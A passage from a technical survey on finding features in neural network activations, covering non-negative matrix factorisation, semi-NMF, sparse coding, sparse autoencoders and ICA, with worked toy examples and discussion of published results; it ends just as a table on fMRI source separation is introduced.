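*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) uses geometry to explain when NMF finds the right parts. The non-negative combinations of a set of factors form a cone with its tip at the origin. In two dimensions, two factors give a wedge. An exact NMF corresponds to a cone that contains all the data and lies within the positive orthant, where no coordinate is negative.

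The miniature layer's activation vectors point at 0°, 22.5° and 45°, so the wedge must cover 0° to 45°. Its lower edge cannot go below 0°, where the second neuron would be negative, so the first factor must point along (1, 0), the first feature's write direction. The second factor can point anywhere from 45° to 90° and still give a perfect reconstruction.

| Second factor (length 1) | Code, first feature only | Code, second feature only | Code, both features |
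|---|---|---|---|
| 45° (second feature) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 60° | (1, 0) | (0.299, 0.816) | (1.299, 0.816) |
| 90° (second neuron) | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (1.707, 0.707) |

As the last row shows, NMF can return the two neurons themselves, the solution we wanted to avoid. Its updates would never change this solution, because the error is already zero. Still, non-negativity has determined one of the two directions.

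### When the factorisation is unique

Donoho and Stodden first show that uniqueness depends on zeros in the data. If every neuron is at least slightly active on every input, the data lie strictly inside the orthant. One can then tilt the coordinate axes slightly towards its middle and still enclose all the data, so there are infinitely many exact solutions.

Their theorem is about images whose parts can each take several positions, like a stick figure with moving limbs. It has three conditions:

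- Each image is a sum of non-negative parts with non-negative coefficients.
- Each part in each position has a pixel of its own, which no other part or position lights up.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

Under these conditions, the true parts are the only exact solution, up to order and scale, of an NMF with one factor for each part in each position. On the face of the true cone where a given part is absent, that part's own pixel is zero, so the face lies on the boundary of the orthant. The third condition ensures that enough images lie on the face to determine its position. A different cone would either extend beyond the face and leave the orthant, or stop short of it and exclude some of the images.

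The miniature layer breaks the second condition because its first neuron is polysemantic, so no neuron responds only to the first feature. If there were such a neuron, it would be inactive whenever the second feature was on alone, so the second factor could not include it. Without one, the second factor can contain too little of the first neuron, and the first factor makes up the shortfall.

This condition is hard for neural networks to meet, because neurons that respond to a single feature are rare. It also can't hold in superposition, where features outnumber neurons. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect NMF to recover a network's features without further assumptions.

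Donoho and Stodden tested their theory on 256 pictures of a stick figure whose four limbs could each take four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but several had faint copies of the torso attached. Every picture contained the torso and exactly one position of each limb, so NMF could add the torso's pixels to all four positions of any one limb without changing the reconstructions. A network feature that is always on would cause the same problem.

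### Choosing among the cones

Many cones can contain the data, so one remedy is to choose the smallest. Donoho and Stodden mention a precedent, the minimum-volume transforms that Craig published in 1994 for remote-sensing data. In the miniature layer, the smallest wedge containing the data runs from 0° to 45°, and its edges are the two write directions.

A related remedy relies on pure examples, which are inputs that activate only one feature. Each lies exactly along a write direction, so the data already include the right factors. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) proposes convex-NMF, which requires every factor to be a weighted average of data points. The factors therefore have to lie within the data's cone. In the miniature layer, they must lie between 0° and 45° and also span that whole range, so again they can only be the write directions.

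Neither remedy requires the features to be independent. If the two features never occurred together, the data would still have edges at 0° and 45°, although ICA would be off by a few degrees. But both remedies depend on pure examples in this layer. If the second feature occurred only with the first, the data would lie at 0° and 22.5°, and both methods would return the sum of the two features instead of the second.

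Hoyer's remedy is to add sparsity. He measures the sparseness of a vector x with n entries as

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

This measure is 0 if all of a vector's entries have the same size and 1 if only one of them is non-zero. The researcher sets a target for the factors, for each factor's coefficients across all inputs, or for both. After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces each constrained vector with the closest non-negative vector that meets the target.

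Hoyer found parts in the badly aligned faces when he set the sparseness of the factors to 0.5 or higher. For the natural images, he instead set the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.85, and got edges and lines rather than blobs. When he constrained the coefficients on the original, well-aligned faces, he got whole faces rather than parts. He concludes that what to make sparse depends on the application. For example, a doctor might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms, and so make the coefficients sparse and leave the factors unconstrained.

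The choice between sparse codes and sparse factors also matters in the miniature layer. The first coefficient is non-zero on 10% of inputs with the true write directions, and on 19% with every other exact solution, so requiring a sparse code favours the features. Requiring sparse factors would instead favour the neurons, because the factor (0.707, 0.707) has a sparseness of 0 and the second neuron, (0, 1), has a sparseness of 1.

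### Reading image networks with NMF

Many image networks pass their activations through a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their activation vectors are non-negative and contain many zeros. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) used NMF to summarise the hidden layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier that runs the same detectors, called channels, at every position in an image. Each layer therefore produces one activation vector per position.

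Olah and colleagues factorised these vectors for one image at a time. Each factor was a combination of channels, and its coefficients formed a map of where in the image that combination was active. This reduced thousands of neuron activations to a few groups. They reported that the groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than those found without the non-negativity constraint, though less efficient at reproducing the activations. This was their impression from using the method, and they did not measure it. They wrote that the groups for one image would not work well for another, so the method describes a network's response to a particular picture and doesn't provide a dictionary for the whole layer.

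The researcher can also choose what to factorise. Olah and colleagues suggest factorising activations to learn what the network detected, gradients to learn what would change its behaviour, and attributions, which estimate each neuron's contribution to the output, to learn what caused its present behaviour.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, extended NMF from single images to whole classes. Their method works as follows:

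1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut out random crops, resize them, and record the network's activations for each crop, averaged over positions.
3. Factorise these activations with NMF and treat each factor as a concept.
4. To encode a new image, keep the factors fixed and find the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild its activations.

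In ResNet50V2, another image classifier, the concepts for the class "chain saw" appeared to be the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's components.

People can find a concept meaningful even if the network doesn't use it. Fel and colleagues therefore multiply the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, pass the altered activations through the rest of the network, and measure how strongly the output depends on each concept. When a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which would have appeared in its training pictures of people clearing snow.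 In tests of whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images, CRAFT helped significantly in two of three scenarios. These results are stronger evidence that the factors are useful than a list of recognisable concepts would be, but they don't show that no other factors would fit.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later work on explaining large vision models, presents CRAFT with the same assumption that activations are non-negative. Rectified activations always meet this assumption, but many language-model activations do not.

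### Semi-NMF and negative activations

NMF cannot reproduce a negative activation, because a sum of non-negative numbers is never negative. Adding a constant to all the activations could make them positive, but it would remove the zeros that help make the solution unique. Semi-NMF, which Ding and colleagues introduced, instead allows dictionary entries of either sign and requires only the coefficients to be non-negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, chose it for language models because activations inside their multilayer perceptrons often take both signs.

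Ding and colleagues motivate semi-NMF through k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of r cluster centres. We can write k-means as X ≈ WH, where the columns of W are the centres and each column of H has a single 1 to mark the chosen centre. The centres can have negative entries, but H cannot. Semi-NMF lets each data point combine several centres in any non-negative amounts.

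The algorithm again alternates between the two matrices. With H fixed, nothing constrains W, and ordinary least squares gives the best choice directly, W = XHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹. For H, the earlier ratio no longer works because its terms may be negative. Ding and colleagues split each matrix M into its positive and negative parts, M = M⁺ − M⁻, and use the update

H_kj ← H_kj × √( [(WᵀX)⁺ + (WᵀW)⁻H]_kj / [(WᵀX)⁻ + (WᵀW)⁺H]_kj )

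Both parts are non-negative, so H stays non-negative. The error also never rises. The algorithm starts from a k-means solution with 0.2 added to every entry of H, because it can't change an entry that is zero. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) points out that entries can still get stuck at zero later, and that an error that never rises doesn't guarantee convergence even to a local optimum. Gillis and Kumar prefer to solve for one row of H at a time, which is also faster.

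Semi-NMF fits data almost as well as a factorisation with no constraints. In a small two-factor example by Ding and colleagues, its error was 0.27944, against 0.27940 for the best unconstrained solution and 0.30877 for convex-NMF. Gillis and Kumar prove that semi-NMF never needs more than one extra factor to match an unconstrained factorisation. Their construction adds a direction equal to minus the sum of all the others, so the directions add up to zero. Raising all of an input's coefficients by the same amount then leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and a large enough amount makes them all non-negative.

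This good fit means that the constraint rules out very little, so it does little to identify features. In the miniature layer, the construction turns the PCA code for the first feature, (0.924, −0.383), into (1.307, 0, 0.383). With one extra factor, even the PCA axes form a valid semi-NMF dictionary.

Even with only two factors, the one direction that NMF had fixed in the miniature layer is no longer fixed. The wedge can now extend outside the positive orthant, so its lower edge can drop below 0°. For example, the factors (1, −1) and (0, 1) also reproduce the data exactly, with the code (1, 1) when only the first feature is on. Donoho and Stodden point out that any cone fits inside a larger one, so non-negative coefficients alone can never make the factors unique.

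The remedies for NMF still help, because they limit the size of the cone or favour some codes over others. Convex-NMF works on data of either sign, and in the miniature layer it again leaves only the two write directions. Shafran and colleagues instead make the factors sparse by setting all but the largest entries of each to zero.

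## Sparsity: describing each input with few active directions

In the miniature layer, non-negativity allowed a range of exact dictionaries, and asking for a sparse code picked out the one whose directions were the features. Sparsity is the main assumption of sparse coding, which can return more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### Counting active directions

The L0 of a code is the number of nonzero entries, and its L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The table gives the average L0 and L1 in the miniature layer for four dictionaries, all of which rebuild the activations exactly. Every direction has length 1.

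| Dictionary | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|
| The two write directions | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| The two neurons | 0.29 | 0.241 |
| The two PCA axes | 0.37 | 0.254 |
| The write directions and a third for "both at once" | 0.19 | 0.198 |

With the write directions, each of the two features needs one coefficient and is on in 10% of inputs, so an input has 0.20 nonzero coefficients on average. Using the neurons as directions takes more coefficients on average because the second feature activates both neurons. Every other pair of directions also takes more than the write directions.

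In the last row, a third direction along (1.707, 0.707) lets a single coefficient describe the 1% of inputs where both features are on. This lowers the average to 0.19, although the layer has only two features. The first feature's coefficient is then zero in that 1% of inputs, even though the feature is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same incentive in real dictionaries, where one direction for a conjunction gives a sparser description than two directions for its parts. So in the miniature layer, sparsity identifies the features only if the researcher allows just two directions.

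### Why L1 replaces L0

Minimising L0 means searching through subsets of directions. There are about 75 million ways to choose five directions out of 100, and no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. Gradient descent can't help either, because a small change to a non-zero coefficient leaves L0 the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The L1 penalty has a usable gradient, which pulls a coefficient towards zero with the same strength however small the coefficient is. The pull from a sum-of-squares penalty weakens as the coefficient shrinks, so few coefficients reach zero.

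For example, suppose a dictionary contains the two neurons and the direction (0.707, 0.707), and we encode the activation vector (0.707, 0.707). The exact code with the smallest sum of squares is (0.354, 0.354, 0.5), which uses all three directions and has an L1 norm of 1.207. Using only the two neurons gives an L1 norm of 1.414, and using only the third direction gives 1, the minimum. Minimizing the L1 norm therefore gives the code with one active direction.

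Unlike L0, L1 depends on the lengths of the directions. Doubling every direction's length halves all the coefficients without making the code any sparser, so methods that use L1 have to hold the lengths fixed.

### Olshausen and Field's experiment

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, set out to explain the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex, which Bell and Sejnowski would soon approach through independence. They minimised

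E = ‖x − As‖² + λ Σᵢ C(sᵢ/σ)

where x is an image patch, A the dictionary, s the code and σ a scaling constant. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. For the cost C(u) they tried |u|, which gives L1, as well as log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²), with similar results.

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find the code that minimises E for each patch.
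2. Keep the codes fixed and move each direction aᵢ slightly, in proportion to the average of sᵢ(x − As), to reduce the remaining error.

In step 1, a coefficient grows with the match between its direction and the patch, and shrinks with the sparsity penalty and with the overlap between its direction and others already in use. The overlap term makes non-perpendicular directions workable. When only the second feature of the miniature layer is on, the match between the first direction and the activation vector is 0.707. Once the second coefficient reaches 1, the overlap term subtracts exactly 0.707, so nothing is left for the first coefficient to represent.

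Olshausen and Field first checked that the algorithm could recover known, non-perpendicular components from artificial images. They then trained 192 directions on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the directions became small, oriented edge patterns at various scales. The average kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, up from 7.0 with a random dictionary, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The higher kurtosis is unsurprising, since the objective favors it. The edge patterns are better evidence for sparsity because the objective has no terms for position or orientation.

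That dictionary had fewer directions than a patch has pixels. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, then examined dictionaries with more directions than the input has effective dimensions.

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) replaced the small gradient steps with a larger update. It first finds a code for each input that uses a limited number of directions. It then updates one direction at a time. For each direction, it takes the inputs that use it and subtracts what the other directions contribute to them. A singular value decomposition of the remainder gives the best new direction and new coefficients for those inputs. Inputs that did not use the direction keep a coefficient of zero for it, so the codes remain sparse.

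### More directions than dimensions

If a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, every activation vector has infinitely many exact codes, so we use sparsity to choose among them. The toy network from Elhage and colleagues, with five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, shows when this works. Suppose every active feature has strength 1.

- If only the feature at 0° is on, projecting onto its neighbour at 72° wrongly gives 0.31. The sparsest exact code has one active direction, the correct one.
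- If the features at 0° and 72° are both on, several pairs of directions can rebuild the activation vector. The code with the smallest L1 is the correct one, with two coefficients of 1.
- If the features at 0° and 144° are both on, their sum points exactly along 72°, with length 0.618. The sparsest code has one active direction, and it belongs to a feature that is off.

Two dimensions are too few when any two features can be on at once. To find how many are enough, Klindt and colleagues apply to neural networks a standard result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of m features are on and their directions are suitably spread out, d dimensions are enough with high probability when d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k). For a million features with 100 on at once, k log(m/k) is about 920. The corresponding expression for reading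 features linearly, k² log m, is about 138,000, though the two expressions are multiplied by different constants.

This result assumes that the dictionary is known. Whether the data also determine the dictionary is a separate question, which uniqueness theorems address.

### Sparse autoencoders

Language models produce activation vectors by the hundreds of millions, and solving an optimisation problem for each is expensive. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that computes the code in one step. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

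z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary of write directions, and the rows of W_enc are read directions. The ReLU makes the code non-negative as well as sparse. Gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The latents are never negative, so the last sum is the L1 norm of the code. Researchers usually fix each column of W_dec to length 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening its column to compensate.

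An SAE can represent the miniature layer perfectly, with the layer's read directions as the encoder rows, its write directions as the decoder columns, and all the biases zero. In practice an SAE has many more latents than the layer has dimensions. Some are often dead, meaning they never or hardly ever activate. Barez and colleagues report that dead latents can make up 10 to 50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE. One remedy is to restart them during training, using inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

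### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes latents too small even when the right ones are active. Suppose one feature is active with strength a and the SAE has found its exact write direction. The loss for a coefficient z is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a coefficient of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets a coefficient of zero. Tibshirani described this effect in statistics in 1996.

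*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests whether shrinkage explains why L1 SAEs reconstruct poorly. It adjusts only the sizes of the coefficients, keeping the decoder and the set of latents active on each input fixed. This closed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised its coefficients by nearly a quarter on average. The same adjustment did not change the average coefficient of a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. A latent's coefficient in an L1 SAE therefore tends to understate a feature's strength, even if the latent's direction is right.

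### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. This controls L0 directly and removes the cause of shrinkage, but it applies the same k to every input. In the miniature layer, a TopK SAE with two latents and k = 1 couldn't rebuild the inputs with both features on. With k = 2, it could use any pair of independent directions, including the neurons, so the constraint wouldn't narrow the choice of directions.

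BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. An average budget of 0.20 latents per input would allow the write directions but not the neurons. After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In the pentagon example, projecting onto a feature's direction gives 1 when only that feature is on and 0.31 when only a neighbour is. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes the false reading but lowers the true one to 0.69, while a JumpReLU with a threshold just above 0.31 removes the false reading and keeps the true one at 1. Training penalises L0 instead of L1. Since the jump has no useful gradient, researchers substitute an artificial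 one near the threshold. A gated SAE also uses separate encoder paths to determine whether a latent is active and to estimate its size.

None of these changes removes the incentive to give conjunctions their own latents. Matryoshka SAEs address it by training nested dictionaries. *HiPACE* (2026) describes their loss as the sum of the reconstruction errors for the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to the full set. Suppose the first two latents in the miniature layer must reconstruct each input on their own, and a third is available only in the full dictionary. If the third latent replaced the first two whenever both features were on, the two-latent reconstruction would be zero on those inputs, with a squared error of 3.41. The first two latents therefore have to stay on, which leaves nothing for the third to reconstruct. This reduces absorption, in which a specific latent suppresses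 a more general one. But *HiPACE* needs an extra assumption to show that the earliest latent aligns with the most general feature.

Barez and colleagues find that no variant is best for every purpose and caution that better reconstruction at the same L0 doesn't reliably improve results on practical tasks.

### The amortisation gap

All these variants still compute each latent from a single linear projection. In statistics, amortised inference means using one learned function instead of a separate optimisation for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding. The amortisation gap is how much worse the SAE's code is than the best sparse code for each input.

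An ordinary SAE cannot avoid the gap in the pentagon. Suppose a latent should equal 1 whenever the feature at 0° is on, whether alone or with one neighbour. Adding either neighbour must not change the latent's value, so its read direction must be perpendicular to both neighbours' write directions. In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. The latent would then depend only on its bias and would be on for every input. Minimising L1 separately for each input does recover these codes exactly.

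O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this in general for signals in M dimensions with at most K of N features on, where K is at least 2 and M is less than N. Their proof starts with inputs that have one feature each. The encoder must also be correct on the sum of any two of these inputs, so each feature's read direction must have a dot product of zero with every other feature's write direction. The matrix of these dot products would then have rank N, but in M dimensions its rank can be at most M. The encoder therefore fails on some signals even when compressed sensing guarantees that a better method would succeed.

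The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse signal. An encoder may still be accurate on most signals that occur in practice, and repeated encoding steps can avoid the limit. The practical size of the gap therefore has to be measured.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured it on artificial activations in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 features active at once. They trained ReLU SAEs, froze the dictionaries, and recomputed the codes by optimising them separately for each input. The table compares both sets of codes with the true ones.

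| True directions | Similarity of learned and true directions | Correlation with true code: encoder | Correlation with true code: re-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Most of the error in the code comes from the encoder when the dictionary is good, but optimising the code barely helps if the dictionary itself is bad.

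Choi and colleagues therefore removed the encoder from training too. Their method finds each input's code with an L1 penalty, re-estimates the active coefficients without the penalty because it shrinks them, and then updates the dictionary. It also penalises directions that are nearly the same and active together. The method recovered the artificial dictionaries almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. On a small language model, Pythia-160M, 9,767 of 12,288 directions were dead when the method used neither the re-estimation nor the similarity penalty. With the re-estimation alone, none were dead.

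The advantage on real models is less clear. When Choi and colleagues used one or five directions to classify text or images, their method did about as well as the best SAEs, though its dictionaries were more similar across training runs. The method takes more compute to train, and they tested it only on small models.

O'Neill and colleagues compared three ways of computing codes on GPT-2 small: a standard encoder, an encoder with a hidden layer, and optimising the code separately for each input. One copy of GPT-4o described 500 latents from each, and another used the descriptions to predict where the latents would activate. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two. A more powerful encoder therefore need not make latents harder to interpret, which some researchers had feared it would. The result for optimisation is less informative because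 the researchers had not tuned their version for this scale.

### Dictionaries made of activation vectors

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary from the model's own activation vectors, without an encoder or gradient descent. ITDA starts with a few common vectors, then goes through the training data and reconstructs each new activation vector from those already in the dictionary. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds the new vector, scaled to length 1.

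ITDA finds each code with matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. For the miniature layer's activation vector (1.707, 0.707), both write directions match equally well. If we pick the first, its coefficient is 1.707 and the second's is 0.5. A variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, re-estimates all the chosen coefficients after every pick, which gives the correct code, (1, 1).

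The order of the data can affect which directions end up in the dictionary. Suppose an input with both features entered the miniature dictionary first, followed by one with only the first feature. Those two directions could already rebuild every input, so the second feature would never get its own direction. Leask and colleagues think ordering could be very important for language models and leave it to future work.

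ITDA's main advantage is that it trains faster and on less data than SAEs. It needed about 1.2 million tokens, where SAEs had used hundreds of millions, and took about eight minutes on GPT-2 small instead of two to eight hours. This let Leask and colleagues build dictionaries for versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. On Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues do not recommend ITDA as a general replacement where SAEs are already available.

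Each direction is also labeled with the prompt and token that produced it, but this label can be misleading. For example, one direction came from the token "a" but responded most strongly to text about helping students with homework.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for the word "bank" might split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank". A larger dictionary might also produce latents that merely detect particular words.

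Choi and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in CLIP, a network that relates images to text. In a dictionary of 3,072 directions, their method gave one for golden retrievers. In a dictionary of 12,288, six directions resembled it, responding to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The larger dictionary also used about four times as many directions per input, so size alone may not explain the change. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes, so splitting also depends on the method.

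Choi and colleagues regard the finer directions as a benefit, and they may be right, but a specific latent need not correspond to a separate feature. In the miniature layer, the third direction splits "first feature" into "first feature alone" and "both features", which makes the code sparser without describing anything new.

### Latents that are on much of the time

Some latents in trained SAEs are dense, meaning active on 10 to 50% of tokens, despite the pressure for sparsity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are a side effect of training. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did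 not have this effect. The result was the same for two dictionary sizes, which is good evidence that the activations themselves contain signals that are often present.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This happens because the ReLU makes latents non-negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. Treating the two latents as separate features would be a mistake, because the quantity varies along a single line.

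Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context, information a language model can always use. Others promote words starting with a particular letter, and still others reconstruct the leading PCA directions. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing its direction lowered that uncertainty.

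Another kind of latent seems to change its meaning from one text to the next. One pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair at a time and used a language model to judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the most responsive pairs, 2 to 5% of cases were unclear when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents may track the currently active topic, although they could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

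## Where the three assumptions agree and where they conflict

Independence, non-negativity and sparsity have so far each come with their own algorithms, which makes them hard to compare. Writing each assumption as a probability distribution over codes makes the comparison easier.

### One model for all three

Suppose each activation vector arises in two steps. A code s is drawn with independent entries from a prior p(s), and then Gaussian noise with variance σ² is added to As. By Bayes' rule, the most probable code for a given x and A minimises

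‖x − As‖²/(2σ²) − Σᵢ log p(sᵢ)

so the prior acts as a penalty. The Laplace distribution, p(s) ∝ exp(−α|s|), has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Substituting it and multiplying by 2σ² gives

‖x − As‖² + 2σ²α Σᵢ |sᵢ|

This is sparse coding with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²α. For example, λ = 0.2 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and coefficients with an average absolute value of 0.1. Changing the prior on the coefficients gives a different method.

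| Prior on each coefficient | Penalty | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | sum of squares | cannot choose between rotations of the code |
| Laplace | L1 | sparse coding |
| flat above zero, impossible below | none | semi-NMF, or NMF if the dictionary is non-negative too |
| exponential (the positive half of a Laplace) | L1 on non-negative coefficients | sparse semi-NMF |

An SAE is close to the last row. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies this objective with unit-length directions of either sign and a bias. Adding the ReLU encoder turns that objective into a standard SAE's. SAEs also usually have more directions than dimensions, while semi-NMF usually has fewer.

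The L1 penalty favors narrow cones over wide ones, which semi-NMF does not. Semi-NMF could rebuild the miniature layer from the directions (1, −1) and (0, 1), because it can use any cone that contains the data. Scaled to length 1, those directions give an average L1 of 0.483, compared with 0.200 for the write directions.

### When ICA and sparse coding coincide

ICA uses the same model with a square, invertible dictionary and no noise. Each activation vector then has exactly one code, Wx with W = A⁻¹, and the probability density of the data is

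p(x | A) = |det W| Πᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ is row i of W. The determinant accounts for how much W stretches or compresses volumes. Maximum-likelihood ICA chooses the W that makes the observed data most probable. Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and Adalı (2016), in *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity*, point out that this is equivalent to minimising the mutual information between the outputs.

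With a Laplace prior, maximising the likelihood means minimising

α Σᵢ E|sᵢ| + log |det A|

Sparse coding without noise minimises only the first term, with the directions held at length 1. If the data are whitened and the directions must be perpendicular, the determinant is constant, so ICA and sparse coding both look for the rotation that gives the smallest average L1 norm.

Without whitening, sparse coding and ICA can rank dictionaries differently. For unit-length directions, the sparse coding score is the sum of the coefficients' average sizes. The ICA score, with the best scale chosen for each direction, is the product of those average sizes, multiplied by the area of the parallelogram that the directions span. In the miniature layer, the two scores still rank the dictionaries in the same order.

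| Dictionary | Sparse coding score | ICA score with a Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| The two write directions | 0.200 | 0.0071 |
| The two neurons | 0.241 | 0.0121 |
| The two PCA axes | 0.254 | 0.0127 |

This overlap makes it hard to credit Bell and Sejnowski's edge filters to independence alone, because their algorithm also assumed something like sparsity through its S-shaped function. The overlap may also explain why Liu and Han found that the write directions of SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training doesn't optimize for this.

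### Overcomplete ICA

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out that neither PCA nor ICA models noise separately from the signal or allows more directions than dimensions. In *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000) generalise ICA to remove both limits.

An overcomplete dictionary allows many exact codes for each input, and the prior determines which one is used. Lewicki and Sejnowski's earlier conference paper, *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, uses a Laplace prior. Without noise, this makes the most probable code the exact code with the smallest L1 norm. That code has no more non-zero entries than the data have dimensions. No fixed matrix of read directions can compute it for every input, because different inputs use different subsets of the dictionary.

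When learning the dictionary, Olshausen and Field judged it by the single best code for each input. Lewicki and Sejnowski instead sum the probability of the data over all possible codes, using a Gaussian centred on the best code to approximate the sum. Their learning rule is similar to a standard ICA rule when the dictionary matrix A is square. In two-dimensional tests with three and four sources, it recovered all the directions but estimated their lengths less precisely. The sources cannot always be recovered, because projecting four numbers onto two loses information.

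Overcomplete ICA is sparse coding with a different way of learning the dictionary. It also depends more on the prior than square ICA does, because an inaccurate prior can give the wrong code even when every direction is right. In square ICA, a somewhat inaccurate prior can still lead to the right directions, which then determine the code exactly.

### The dispute over brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen over time in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Neuroscientists use ICA to split the recordings into spatial maps, each with its own time course. In the terms used here, each voxel is an input, the time courses are the dictionary and the maps are the code.

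Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most popular ICA algorithms, infomax and FastICA, succeed on fMRI data because the maps are sparse. They built pairs of artificial maps on a 100 × 100 voxel grid. Each map had an active rectangle, covering 15% of the grid in one map and 20% in the other. The maps are independent if the rectangles overlap on exactly 3% of the grid, since 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.

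| Case | Overlap of the boxes | Spread of values inside the boxes | Independent? | Infomax and FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | wide | yes | both succeed |
| 2 | 3% | narrow | yes | both fail |
| 3 | none | wide | no | both succeed |
| 4 | none | narrow | no | both succeed |

So both algorithms failed on independent maps and succeeded on dependent ones. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which learned each source's distribution, succeeded in case 2 and did less well in case 4. When Daubechies and colleagues shrank the boxes to 4% and 5% of the grid, infomax and FastICA worked at every overlap they tried.

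They then scanned three people watching two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering 120° of a disc. An overlap of 40° makes the wedges independent within the disc, because each wedge then covers a third of the other, just as it covers a third of the disc. This overlap gave at best a slight advantage. Analysing the whole brain, instead of only the area that responds to the disc, made the maps sparser and usually improved the results.

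Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the failures came from the shape of the distributions. An ICA source is the whole map, including the background. With medium or large boxes, the map's values have two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, but the versions of infomax and FastICA that Daubechies and colleagues used are suited to distributions with one sharp peak and long tails. Calhoun and colleagues generated independent sources with the same distributions and added a "very large" box that covered most of the grid. The table gives the separation error, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts as good below 0.1.

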